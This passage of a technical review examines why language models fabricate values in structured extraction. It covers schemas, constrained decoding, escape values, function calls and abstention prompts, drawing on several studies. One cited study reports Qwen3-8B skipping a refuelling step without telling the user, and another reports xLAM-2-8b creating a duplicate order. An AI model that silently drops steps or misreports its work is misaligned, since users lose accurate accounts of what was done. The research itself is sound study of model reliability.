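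Of the 2,136 values requested in the first session with the basic prompt, the three models together left out 298 that the papers contained, got 81 wrong and fabricated 19. Across the study, missing or incorrect values made up 91.4% of all errors. Fabrications made up between 0.7% and 14.4%, depending on the model and the kind of data. The main exception was Gemini's first set of background details, which had 11 fabrications and 13 missing values. When the researchers asked Gemini to review and improve its answers, only one fabrication remained in that session.

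Turner and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a model can leave fields empty. In one of their three tasks, GPT-4o extracted 12 scanner settings from 44 brain-imaging papers, which commonly report only some of the 12, so the model had to recognise when a setting was missing. Its scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, similar to those of trained human annotators, so it can't have invented values very often. Many of its disagreements with the annotators turned out not to be errors, and most of its real errors were comparable to human ones.

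Better models may be part of the reason. In the pilot tests, GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4 often made up diagnostic terms outside the permitted list of 41. The quality of the reference answers also matters. Turner and colleagues reviewed every disagreement between GPT-4o and the human annotators until they could explain it, so they were less likely than the hydropower researchers to count a correct value as invented.

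### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | Models | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Three small open models, 2025 or earlier | Share of returned values that are right | 19–21% |
| Vieira-Vieira and colleagues | GPT-5.4, 2026 | Share of returned anaesthesia methods that are right | 32.5% |
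| Oami and colleagues | Three commercial models, 2024 | Fabrications as a share of all errors | 0.7–14.4% |
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024 | Performance against reviewed human annotations | 0.91–0.97 |
| *MOLE* | Seven models, 2025 or earlier | Share of dataset licences that are right | 15–30% |

None of these figures is a fabrication rate like the one in the worked example, where the model invented a date in 20% of the reports that had none. In *MOLE*, papers often omit the licence, and the models could answer "unknown". But the answer key can contain a licence taken from the dataset's web page, so a model that correctly reports that the paper gives none gets no credit, and the scores don't measure how often a model made up a licence. Missing information clearly lowered the scores for this field, which rose by 11 to 35 percentage points when the models could also read the page that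 hosts the dataset.

Studies also classify the same error differently. Suppose a trial reports deaths after 90 days but not after 28, and a model gives the 90-day figure as the 28-day one. Oami and colleagues count this as incorrect data because the figure comes from the wrong time point, while ExtractBench's rules make it a hallucination because the 28-day field is absent. The low share of fabrications that Oami and colleagues report may therefore leave out some values that other researchers would include.

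The proportion of fabrications among a model's errors also depends heavily on how many fields are absent. If only 10 of the 1,000 reports in the worked example lacked a date, the same model would produce about 30 wrong dates, 20 false nulls and 2 invented dates, so fabrications would make up about 4% of its errors. When 300 reports lack a date, fabrications make up 63%. The sepsis studies probably resembled the first case, since nearly every clinical study reports its design and participants. A model can therefore invent a value for one in five absent fields even when fabrications are a small share of its errors.

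Low precision doesn't reveal the fabrication rate either. The small hydropower models returned about four wrong values for every right one. Assuming they found every field that was present, they filled in all of the absent fields if a fifth of the fields were present, but only about one absent field in eight if 3% were present.

Comparisons may also be getting harder. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 117 publications and found that work using large language models tended to report results less well, especially figures such as recall.

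To measure how often a model invents publication dates, the librarian needs enough undated reports in the test set. If there are only five, a model that invents a date for 20% of undated reports has about a one-in-three chance of inventing none.

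## Output formats that leave no place for "not found"

A model can report that a date is missing only if the output format allows it, and some formats do not. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) describes a system at the software company Box that extracts details from contracts. The paper's sample format has three required fields for the document's name, its effective date and a list of the parties. A model could leave the list empty or write "not stated" as the name, but the effective date has to be a date, so the format permits no correct output for a contract without one. The paper nevertheless lists better handling of missing values as an advantage of its approach.

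### Schemas and masking

A schema lists the keys that a JSON output may contain and the values each key may take. The librarian might write this one for the groundwater report:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "title":    {"type": "string"},
    "language": {"type": "string"},
    "date":     {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
    "doi":      {"type": "string", "pattern": "^10\\."},
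    "subject":  {"type": "string", "enum": ["defence", "tourism", "banking"]},
    "keywords": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}, "minItems": 3}
  },
  "required": ["title", "language", "date", "doi", "subject", "keywords"]
}
```

The output must contain every key listed under "required". An enum limits a field to a fixed list, the pattern makes the DOI start with "10.", and "minItems" sets a minimum number of entries. The groundwater report has no date, no DOI and no subject on the list. If it also prints no keywords, any output that fits this schema contains at least six values that the report does not support.

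Function calls use the same kind of schema. A developer describes a function, such as a weather lookup, and the model writes the function's inputs, called arguments, as JSON. A program then runs the function with those arguments.

A developer can simply put the schema in the prompt. The model may then still break it, for instance by answering in prose. The alternative is constrained decoding, in which software works out at every step which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding* (a different team from the one behind *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*), give the formula, which for an allowed token *s* comes to

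$$P_C(s) = \frac{P(s)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s' \in V_C} P(s')$$

Here *P*(*s*) is the model's own probability for the token, *V<sub>C</sub>* is the set of allowed tokens, and *Z* is their total probability.

Suppose a user asks a model for the mood of the replies to a social media post, but gives it only the post. The numbers below are invented, and each value is one token to keep the example simple.

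| Next token | No constraint | Three moods allowed | Escape value also allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a refusal in prose | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| "mixed" | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| "positive" | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "negative" | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| "insufficient_evidence" | 0.02 | 0 | 0.20 |

When the schema allows only the three moods, their total probability before the constraint, *Z*, is 0.08. Dividing by *Z* raises the probability of "mixed" from 0.05 to 0.625. A model that would have refused nine times out of ten now gives a mood every time. Adding "insufficient_evidence" to the schema lets the model abstain and raises *Z* to 0.10, but "mixed" still has a probability of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for "insufficient_evidence".

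The escape value does badly because masking ignores meaning. The prose refusal and "insufficient_evidence" mean the same thing, but the software divides the refusal's 0.90 among the allowed tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, so most of it goes to the moods. For sampling to produce the escape value 90% of the time, its probability before masking would have to be 0.72 instead of 0.02.

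In real outputs, the mask applies from the first token, which must be an opening brace. By the time the model reaches the mood field, it is continuing a half-written record, so a prose refusal may already have little probability for the mask to redistribute.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove that constrained decoding can't make a correct answer less likely if the schema permits it, because the answer's probability is divided by *Z*, which is at most 1. In the example, the probability of "insufficient_evidence" rises from 0.02 to 0.20. But the proof counts only answers that a program can extract, which excludes the prose refusals. A human reader would have accepted 92% of the unconstrained responses and only 20% of the constrained ones. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply when the schema excludes the correct answer. In their experiments, constrained decoding matched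 or beat unconstrained decoding with the same prompt, but they used mathematics and word puzzles, all of which have answers.

### One question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how often models fabricate when only the output format changes. The main test used 40 invented social media posts. Each came with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe the reaction in one of three formats:

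- two to four sentences of prose;
- JSON with an escape value in every field, either "insufficient_evidence" or null;
- JSON with no escape values, which required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation.

The prompt included the schemas, but no software enforced them in this part of the study. A program scored the JSON outputs and counted any concrete value in these fields as a fabrication, since the models saw no replies. Another language model judged the prose answers, and a second judge from a different model family agreed with it 93% of the time. As a control, Usman showed models posts with three real replies that agreed with each other, and the judge flagged none of the resulting answers as fabricated.

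The table gives the share of trials with a fabrication. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except the two JSON figures for Claude Opus 4.8, which come from 53.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
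| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 2B (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The result was clearest for GPT-5.5. It fabricated in one of 40 trials when answering in prose, never when the format included escape values, and in all 40 when the format left them out. For example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not seen. The posts and the question were the same throughout, so the format must have caused the difference.

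The results from the nine open-weight models support a weaker conclusion. On average, these models fabricated in 91% of trials in prose, 94% with a schema that included escape values, and 100% with a schema that had none. They invented a reaction almost every time even when they could have said that they had no information, so the schema could raise the rate only slightly. Usman's claim that the form itself causes hallucination therefore rests mainly on the GPT-5.5 results, with some support from Gemma 4 E4B.

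The question may explain the high rates in prose. A post's topic and its thousands of likes suggest a likely reaction, and a model may state that inference as fact. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked for facts missing from the prompt and found no fabrications in 5,760 responses. It varied the prompt's format, not the output's, so it doesn't contradict the result for GPT-5.5. But it suggests that a missing fact, like the groundwater report's date, is easier to recognise than the lack of a basis for judging a mood.

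### When software enforces the escape value

The schemas in the main test were requested but not enforced, so a model could still refuse in prose. Usman therefore repeated the test under constrained decoding with five of the open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Phi-4 14B. They fabricated in 98–100% of trials without escape values and in 100% with them, even though the software allowed escape values at every relevant field.

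None of the five ever used the escape on the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Two of them used it on a fourth field, the level of controversy, nine times for Qwen2.5 7B and three for Llama 3.1 8B. A typical output of this kind gave a positive sentiment, three themes and an invented quotation, then "insufficient_evidence" for controversy. (The text counts 203 trials in all, but the table has five sets of 40.)

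The data don't establish Usman's conclusion that the models notice the option and decline to use it where it would leave them without an answer. They record which values the models output, not how probable the alternatives were, and the masking example produces the same pattern without any such choice. If "positive" starts out more probable than "insufficient_evidence", masking leaves it more probable. Sentiment labels such as "positive" and "mixed" are also far more common in ordinary text than "insufficient_evidence". The apparent selectivity comes from 12 outputs by two models, and the other three models never used the escape value. Recording that value's probability in each field, with and without real replies, would better test whether the models had detected the missing evidence.

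The experiment shows that permitting an escape value is not enough for these models. Usman tested GPT-5.5 and Claude only with schemas in the prompt, so the results don't show what happens when software enforces a schema on them.

### Instructions and types of field

In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no data on reactions cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. Usman then gave six models the instruction along with the schema that had no escape values. Four of them, GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 4 models, fabricated as often as they did without it. Opus mostly refused with or without the instruction. Phi-4's fabrication rate dropped from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field, which the schema did not allow and constrained decoding would have prevented.

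This part of the study had only ten trials per model. Ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true fabrication rate as low as 72%, so the instruction may have had a modest effect that the test missed, but it did not have the large effect seen in prose. A developer who has tested an instruction on prose answers would need to retest it after switching to JSON.

Usman also ran a second set of trials with 20 customer support tickets. These recorded details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but the customer's call had no transcript. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0% of trials in prose, 0% with escape values and 100% without. The results for each field show where the 100% came from:

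| Field in the schema without escape values | Trials in which GPT-5.5 fabricated |
|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment (enum) | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints (list with a minimum length) | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation (free text) | 0 of 20 |

The model could write in the quotation field that no quotation was available, but the sentiment enum had no such option. From "priority: high, prior contacts: 3", the model reported that the customer was frustrated. A human agent might guess the same, but the database stores the guess as the customer's sentiment. The paper's own ticket results contradict its summary's claim that GPT-5.5 makes up customer quotations. Its results also don't support its warning that lists with a minimum length leave no room for a disclaimer, since the model avoided fabricating complaints in 17 of 20 trials.

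### Refusals that break the program

The three Claude models behaved very differently. On the social media posts, Sonnet fabricated in at least 90% of trials in every format. Haiku, the smallest, refused in all 40 trials to fill in the schema that had no escape values, and explained why in prose. Opus, the largest, refused in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in seven.

Haiku refused every time when the schema had no escape values, but when they were added, it filled in the form and fabricated in 58% of trials. The escape values may have made the form look answerable, so the model no longer refused it as a whole.

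Usman argues that this resistance comes from training, not size. The order of the three models shows that resistance does not simply increase with size, but the models differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The behaviour also varies by subject. On the support tickets, no Claude model fabricated in any format. Haiku and Sonnet refused the schema without escape values in all 20 trials each, although Sonnet had invented the mood of a crowd 90% of the time. Usman suggests that inventing what one customer said may trigger safety training that summarising a crowd does not. General caution can't explain the refusals, because all four of these commercial models filled in every field correctly when the ticket included a transcript.

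A refusal in prose avoids a false record, but a program expecting JSON can't parse it. If the program discards the response and tries again, it may eventually get a fabricated answer. In the ticket trials, Opus more usefully returned JSON in a format of its own, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman calls this a structured refusal. A program that knew the format could read the reason.

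Usman ran the whole study alone, using only English posts and tickets generated from templates. The small samples matter little for the most extreme results, since 40 fabrications in 40 trials imply a true rate of at least 91%. It is less certain how far these results generalise. Usman reached the commercial models through two command-line coding tools that may add hidden instructions, and argues that these would make the effect look smaller. But instructions written for coding tools could equally push a model to complete the form. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several newer models, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on them.

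The closest follow-up, *Padding to k* (2026), finds that when a schema requires a minimum number of items, open-weight models pad their lists, typically with real terms from the document that do not belong in the list. It cites an audit of threat-intelligence reports that found the same type of error even without a minimum. An estimated 65.6% of the wrong items were background mentions, and 1.2% had no support in the report. A padded keyword list for the groundwater report might therefore contain words that appear in the text, which makes the padding harder to spot.

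### When the answer fits the schema

Enforcing a schema has little effect on accuracy when the correct answer is one of the permitted values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. The main tests put the schema in the prompt. For three models and 115 meeting transcripts, the researchers also had the provider enforce it. "Correct values" in the table are values that exactly match the reference answer.

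| Model | Correct values, schema in prompt | Correct values, schema enforced | Valid outputs, schema in prompt | Valid outputs, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 27.0% | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.0% | 21.2% | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 17.3% | 86.9% | 80.8% |

Even these small changes mostly reflect how many outputs were valid, because an output that breaks the schema scores zero for accuracy. Dividing accuracy by the share of valid outputs gives about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24–25% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 21% for GPT-5.4, with or without enforcement.

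The result doesn't conflict with PhantomFill, because every answer in the benchmark is present in the source material. In that case, which the proof in *Constrained Decoding* covers, masking removes only invalid outputs. The benchmark doesn't test how enforcement affects a field with no answer.

It does show that output can fit the schema and still contain wrong values. On the text questions, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's outputs fitted the schema, but only 82.5% of the values exactly matched the reference answers, and fewer than half of the records had every value right. Exact matching counts "USA" as wrong if the reference answer is "United States", but other errors are real. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target market as ages 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35", an error that no format check could catch.

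### Missing arguments in function calls

OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* warns that a model always tries to follow the schema and may therefore hallucinate if the input is unrelated to it. The guide suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. This warning covers input such as a recipe sent to the librarian's system. The groundwater report is a harder case because it is the right kind of document and lacks only some of the fields.

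With function calls, the missing information is often something the user forgot to mention. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes a weather function that requires a location. If the user asks only "What's the weather?", Claude Opus is much more likely than Claude Sonnet to ask where, while Sonnet may guess and call the function with "New York, NY". Anthropic's *Define tools* similarly warns that Haiku models may infer missing arguments.

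Strict mode, which enforces the function's schema, would not prevent this, because "New York, NY" is a valid string. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* recommends strict mode for cases where the model passes arguments that are not in the schema or values outside an enum.

Developers can also force a model to call a function. According to Anthropic, the service then writes the start of the response itself, so the model produces no text before the call, even if the user has asked for some. The model therefore can't ask for the location first, just as constrained decoding prevents it from refusing in prose. It can still ask if the developer lets it choose whether to call a function. If a program accepts only function calls, the developer could add a second function that reports what is missing.

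Sometimes the function needed for a request is missing. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a user asked to buy shares after the researchers had removed the function for placing orders. The open model xLAM-2-8b called it anyway, with correct arguments. When the function became available on the next turn, the model called it again, creating a duplicate order. The same pattern appeared in 92.3% of 78 such failures the researchers examined. Qwen3-8B correctly asked how many litres of fuel a user wanted, but when the refuelling function was missing, it skipped that step without telling the user and started the engine. Asking for a detail and reporting that a task is impossible seem to be separate abilities, so developers need to test both.

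### Rewriting the librarian's schema

The librarian's schema can be changed to allow a true answer about the groundwater report. Every key in this version is required, but the listing omits the lines that make them required.

```json
{
  "result": {"anyOf": [
    {
      "kind":   {"type": "string", "enum": ["refusal"]},
      "reason": {"type": "string",
                 "enum": ["unreadable", "wrong_document", "other"]}
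    },
    {
      "kind":        {"type": "string", "enum": ["record"]},
      "title":       {"type": ["string", "null"]},
      "language":    {"type": ["string", "null"]},
      "date_status": {"type": "string", "enum":
                      ["stated", "not_stated", "unclear", "not_applicable"]},
      "date":        {"type": ["string", "null"]},
      "doi_status":  {"type": "string", "enum":
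                      ["stated", "not_stated", "unclear", "not_applicable"]},
      "doi":         {"type": ["string", "null"]},
      "subject":     {"type": "string", "enum":
                      ["defence", "tourism", "banking", "none_of_these"]},
      "keywords":    {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}}
    }
  ]}
}
```

In a correct record for the report, the date and DOI now each have the status "not_stated" and the value null, the subject is "none_of_these", and the list of keywords is empty. The PDF alone doesn't show whether anyone has registered a DOI, so "not applicable" would be correct only if something in the report ruled one out.

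**Every enum should have an escape value.** The best argument for this rule is PhantomFill's result for GPT-5.5, whose fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% when the schema had escape values. An escape value makes a correct answer possible, but not necessarily likely. The open models fabricated in 60–100% of trials despite the escape values, and Haiku fabricated more with them than without. Developers should therefore measure how often their model uses the escape value before relying on it.

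Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns that Claude may change the capitalization of an enum value, typically in a letter that follows a space. A program that looks for "Not stated" could then miss "Not Stated" and store it as a real value. Lower-case values with underscores make this less likely, and a comparison that ignores case avoids the problem.

**Other fields can allow null.** OpenAI requires every field to appear in the output, so allowing null takes the place of making a field optional. For an enum field, null must be in both the type and the list of values. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Assign null when information not available in structured outputs*, a developer allowed null as a type but listed only "John" and "Joe" as values. The model never returned null, even though the prompt told it to return only null. OpenAI's own guide also omits null from the list in its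 example of an optional temperature unit, which includes only "F" and "C".

Anthropic allows at most 16 fields per request that accept more than one type, and a nullable field counts as one. Bayer's system has 44 fields, so it would need several requests or another way to mark gaps. An escape value written as ordinary text inside an enum doesn't count towards the limit. For schemas that are too complex, Anthropic suggests making fields required and having Claude fill in a reasonable default. If a date is missing, that would put an assumed value into the catalogue unless the default is an escape value.

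A null value doesn't show why a field is empty, and a model can return null for a date it simply missed.

**It helps to drop minimum counts and overly precise formats.** A minimum of three keywords forces the model to supply three, whatever the report contains. Even a minimum of one causes trouble. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026), the instructions for reading hospital discharge notes allow "not_documented" in some enums and null for counts, but ask for at least the entry "other" in lists when the note is indeterminate. A count of "other" entries will therefore mix unusual findings with missing ones.

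The original schema's date format causes a similar error, because it accepts only a full date. If a report gives only "March 2021", the model has to invent a day. The new schema accepts any text, so a program must then standardize the dates. A model may still list unsupported keywords after the minimum is removed. In the audit cited by *Padding to k*, a maximum of three items raised precision for one type of entity from 6% to 38%, but a maximum can also cut off correct entries.

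**The status field works better before the value field.** Once the model has written "not_stated", null is the natural continuation. If it writes a date first, it will probably label that date "stated". OpenAI outputs keys in schema order. Anthropic moves required keys ahead of optional ones, so making both fields required keeps them in order.

The status also separates different kinds of gap, which null alone cannot do. For example, "unclear" could cover a report with two conflicting dates. But a model can still write "stated" and then invent a date. The schema above also permits "not_stated" followed by a date, although a program can easily flag that contradiction. The argument for putting the status before the date rests on how generation works, and none of these studies tested it. The hydropower study is a reason for caution, since precision collapsed when the researchers first asked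 whether each field was present.

**It helps to include a refusal that a program can read.** The first branch of the new schema does this, similar to Opus's structured refusal. In another forum thread, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a contributor suggested a separate "insufficient_info" branch to a developer whose required email field had filled up with junk. OpenAI does not accept a choice between branches at the top level of a schema, so the example puts the choice inside a field called "result".

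Both vendors already have a way to signal refusals, but they describe it as a response to unsafe requests, so a developer can't rely on it when a report just lacks a date. If the schema has its own refusal branch, a model may reject a whole report when only one field is missing, and the librarian would then lose a correct title and language. The reasons in the example therefore apply to the document as a whole.

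## Offering an "unknown" option in the prompt

A schema with escape values lets a model report that a date is missing, but the prompt has to specify when to use them. Models don't always follow that instruction. In the forum thread *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer told GPT-5.2 to leave every field at its default value if the input held nothing meaningful, but the model filled in the fields anyway. This didn't happen when the developer repeated the test outside OpenAI's web playground.

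### Three instructions that sound alike

Developers use three instructions to encourage abstention, and each sets a different condition for it.

| Instruction | Example for the groundwater report | When the model should abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | "You may answer 'not stated'." | Up to the model |
| Request to abstain when unsure | "If you are unsure of the date, answer 'not stated'." | When its confidence is low |
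| Statement that the answer may not exist | "The report may not give a date. If it doesn't, answer 'not stated'." | When the report gives no date |

Being unsure of a date is different from the date being missing. A model that mistakes the date of the last well measurement for the publication date may be quite sure of it, in which case asking it to abstain when unsure won't prevent the error. If the report gives a publication date but the scan is blurred, the model may be unsure and wrongly return "not stated". A model that has read the whole report and found no date can be confident that "not stated" is correct.

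Vendors' advice often combines these instructions. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends explicitly allowing Claude to say "I don't know", which Anthropic says can drastically reduce false information. The guide's sample prompt, about a report on a company takeover, gives Claude a set sentence to use if it is unsure or if the report lacks the necessary information. For documents of more than 20,000 tokens, the guide suggests asking for exact quotes first, with "No relevant quotes found" as the fallback. It also recommends telling Claude to use only the documents provided. It gives no figures for how well these techniques work. OpenAI's advice covers only input that doesn't fit the schema.

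A prompt to go with the librarian's new schema could read:

```text
Fill in the record using only the attached report.

The report may not give every field. Many reports have no DOI,
and some have no publication date.

- If the report gives the date or DOI, copy it and set its
  status to "stated".
- If it does not, set the status to "not_stated" and the value
  to null.
- If it gives conflicting values, set the status to "unclear"
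  and the value to null.
- The date of a measurement is not a publication date.
- Check the title page, the footers and the back cover before
  deciding that a field is missing.

It is possible that none of the listed subjects fits the report.
If none does, choose "none_of_these".
```

This prompt bases abstention on what the report contains and doesn't mention confidence. The line about measurements is meant to prevent a likely fabrication, and the one about footers should keep the model from answering "unknown" when the report contains the answer. The wording is only an example, and the librarian would need to test it.

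### Two hundred bacteria that do not exist

Many models give an answer even when the prompt explicitly offers "unknown" as an option. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) made up 200 names of bacterial species, 50 of each of four types: pairs of English words ("Amber Field"), invented Latin names ("Solispira lumina"), a real genus with an invented species name ("Mycobacterium ferrum"), and an invented genus with a real species name ("Temporibacter coli").

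The researchers asked 57 models, released between 2023 and 2025, to rate how much they knew about each species as "Limited", "Moderate" or "Extensive". The prompt told them to respond "NA" if the name was not a real or recognised species or they had no information to base a rating on. Of 11,399 responses, 66% were "NA" and 33.6% rated a species that doesn't exist. The share of these ratings ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, with GPT-5 at 2.5% and Grok 4 at 4%.

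Münch and colleagues also compared three versions of the prompt. The table shows how often models rated an invented species.

| Prompt | Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Brief definitions of the ratings | 1.5% | 98% |
| Fuller definitions and the sentence about "NA" | 0.5% | 97.5% |
| Numerical criteria and the sentence about "NA" | 0% | 74% |

The larger models hardly needed the help. For Llama 3 8B, the version that introduced the sentence about "NA" reduced the number of invented names it rated by just one in 200. The improvement came with the third version, which replaced general descriptions with criteria such as fewer than ten scientific articles and no complete genome sequence. So the weak model may have benefited more from concrete criteria than from the option itself. Even with the third version, it rated about three-quarters of the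 invented species.

A rating is a milder error than an invented fact. The ratings implied some knowledge of *Solispira lumina* but made no specific claim about it, such as that it can swim. An invented species also has no articles and no genome, so it fits the third prompt's definition of "Limited" fairly well. The 33.6% therefore probably overstates how often these models would have described the species in detail.

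The results for real species show a possible drawback. Münch and colleagues asked 22 models the same question about 3,884 well-documented bacteria. GPT-5-nano, which did best on invented names, and GPT-4 each answered "NA" for about twice as many of the real species as other models did. Some of those answers may reflect gaps in the models' knowledge, but GPT-5-nano's success on invented names seems to come partly from a general tendency to answer "NA".

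When the researchers asked about traits, such as whether a species can move, they removed the option and made the models choose. They used the ratings from the separate question as a filter instead. Balanced accuracy, which gives each possible answer equal weight however common it is, averaged 72.6% for species that a model had rated "Limited", 76.2% for "Moderate" and 79.7% for "Extensive". The benefit varied by trait. Keeping only the "Extensive" species raised accuracy on Gram staining, a standard test of the cell wall, from 69.5% to 98.1%, but lowered accuracy on tolerance of extreme environments by 7 points.

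### Telling the model that every option may be wrong

For multiple-choice questions, telling the model that all the options may be wrong works clearly better than the other two instructions. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions that each had ten options. The models could choose one of the nine wrong options or answer "ABSTAIN". Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong answer lost 1 and abstaining scored 0.

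A model might choose a wrong option because it can't do the mathematics, so Kim and Jung counted only questions that the same model had answered correctly in all three attempts with the full list of options. They also dropped 119 of the original 1,237 questions because the answer key was faulty or another option could be correct. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and deleting the official answer of 1:4 left the equivalent 15:60 on the list.

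They then compared three instructions. The first stated only that the scoring rule allowed "ABSTAIN" and that the model should maximise its expected score. The second told the model to abstain if unsure, and the third told it to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong option.

| Model | Permission | If unsure | If none is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
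| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

On average, the request to abstain when unsure was almost no better than permission (35% against 36%), and it made three of the six models worse. The statement about the options reduced the average to 21%. A likely reason is that these models could solve the problems, so they were not unsure and the condition "if you are unsure" didn't apply. The condition "if none of the given choices is correct" matched what they had found.

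Even with the best instruction, a model may work out the right answer and then pick something else. GPT-5-mini calculated the sum of a series as 1.58198, identified 1.618 as the closest remaining choice, and chose it. On another question it calculated 3, which was not listed, then cited a related problem whose answer is 6 and concluded that 6 must be the intended answer. In both cases the model seems to have treated the list as evidence that one of the options must be right. The same could happen if a librarian asked a model to classify a report about groundwater and the only subjects listed were defence, tourism and banking.

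The problem appears to be larger outside this setting. On a set of 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 42.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. The two sets differ in several ways, including the number of options, but mathematical answers are unusually easy to check. When Kim and Jung asked for an answer without written reasoning, as many extraction systems do, the rate also rose, from 13.6% to 69.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 27.6% to 58.4% for GPT-4.1-mini.

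The study did not offer "ABSTAIN" on the intact questions, so it can't show how often the instruction would have led models to abstain on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. This is worth checking because *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* found that models abstained nearly as often when the list contained the correct answer as when it didn't.

### Stating a penalty for wrong answers

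Kim and Jung also kept the best instruction and varied the penalty. Changing it from −0.5 to −1 or −2 never moved a model's rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. All three penalties were mild. A correct answer earned 4 points, so guessing was worthwhile above an 11% chance of being right at the lowest penalty and above 33% at the highest. A model that recognised every option as wrong should have abstained at all three penalties.

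*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests much larger penalties. Its test, RiskEval, gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "ABSTAIN", and deducts between 0.1 and 100 points for an error. At a penalty of 10, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 91% likely to be right. At a penalty of 100, the threshold is 99%. Ten models answered three sets of questions, from school mathematics to the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam.

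The models continued to answer almost every question, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, well below the level that would justify answering. Its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence on only 26% of the questions. When the researchers discarded answers whose stated confidence was too low to justify answering, its score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where an error at a high penalty scores nearly −1. All ten models improved, but none reached zero, the score for abstaining on every question, because their stated confidence was too high.

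Asking the models to abstain when they were not confident enough hardly changed anything. The wording may be part of the reason, because both versions of the prompt also included an instruction to provide a "best answer". The models also had to work out the 91% or 99% threshold themselves.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows that a prompt's wording can matter much more than the threshold it states. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions, all of which had answers. Following a rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, the prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being correct was below a stated threshold, such as 75%. Changing the wording while keeping the threshold at 75% had large effects.

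| Wording | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| The rule plus a request for a brief reply | 9% |
| The rule as Kalai and colleagues phrased it | 20% |
| The rule as a penalty in points | 24% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

Two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 10% and 35%. By contrast, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect when the prompt included the "I abstain" line, and lowered abstention by 5.5 points when it didn't. A model that followed the rule would abstain more as the threshold rose.

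Besides judging their own accuracy poorly, the models had trouble applying the rule itself. In another test, Moon showed each model a candidate answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain under the rule. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 meant following the rule and 0 meant ignoring the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test but still barely adjusted how often they abstained when answering questions themselves.

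The 91% abstention rate is also far too high. When told never to abstain, the same models got about 47% of the questions right. With the "I abstain" line, they answered only 9% of the questions and got most of those right, or about 8% of the total. Some of the lost correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, but a user would also have lost most of the ones that weren't.

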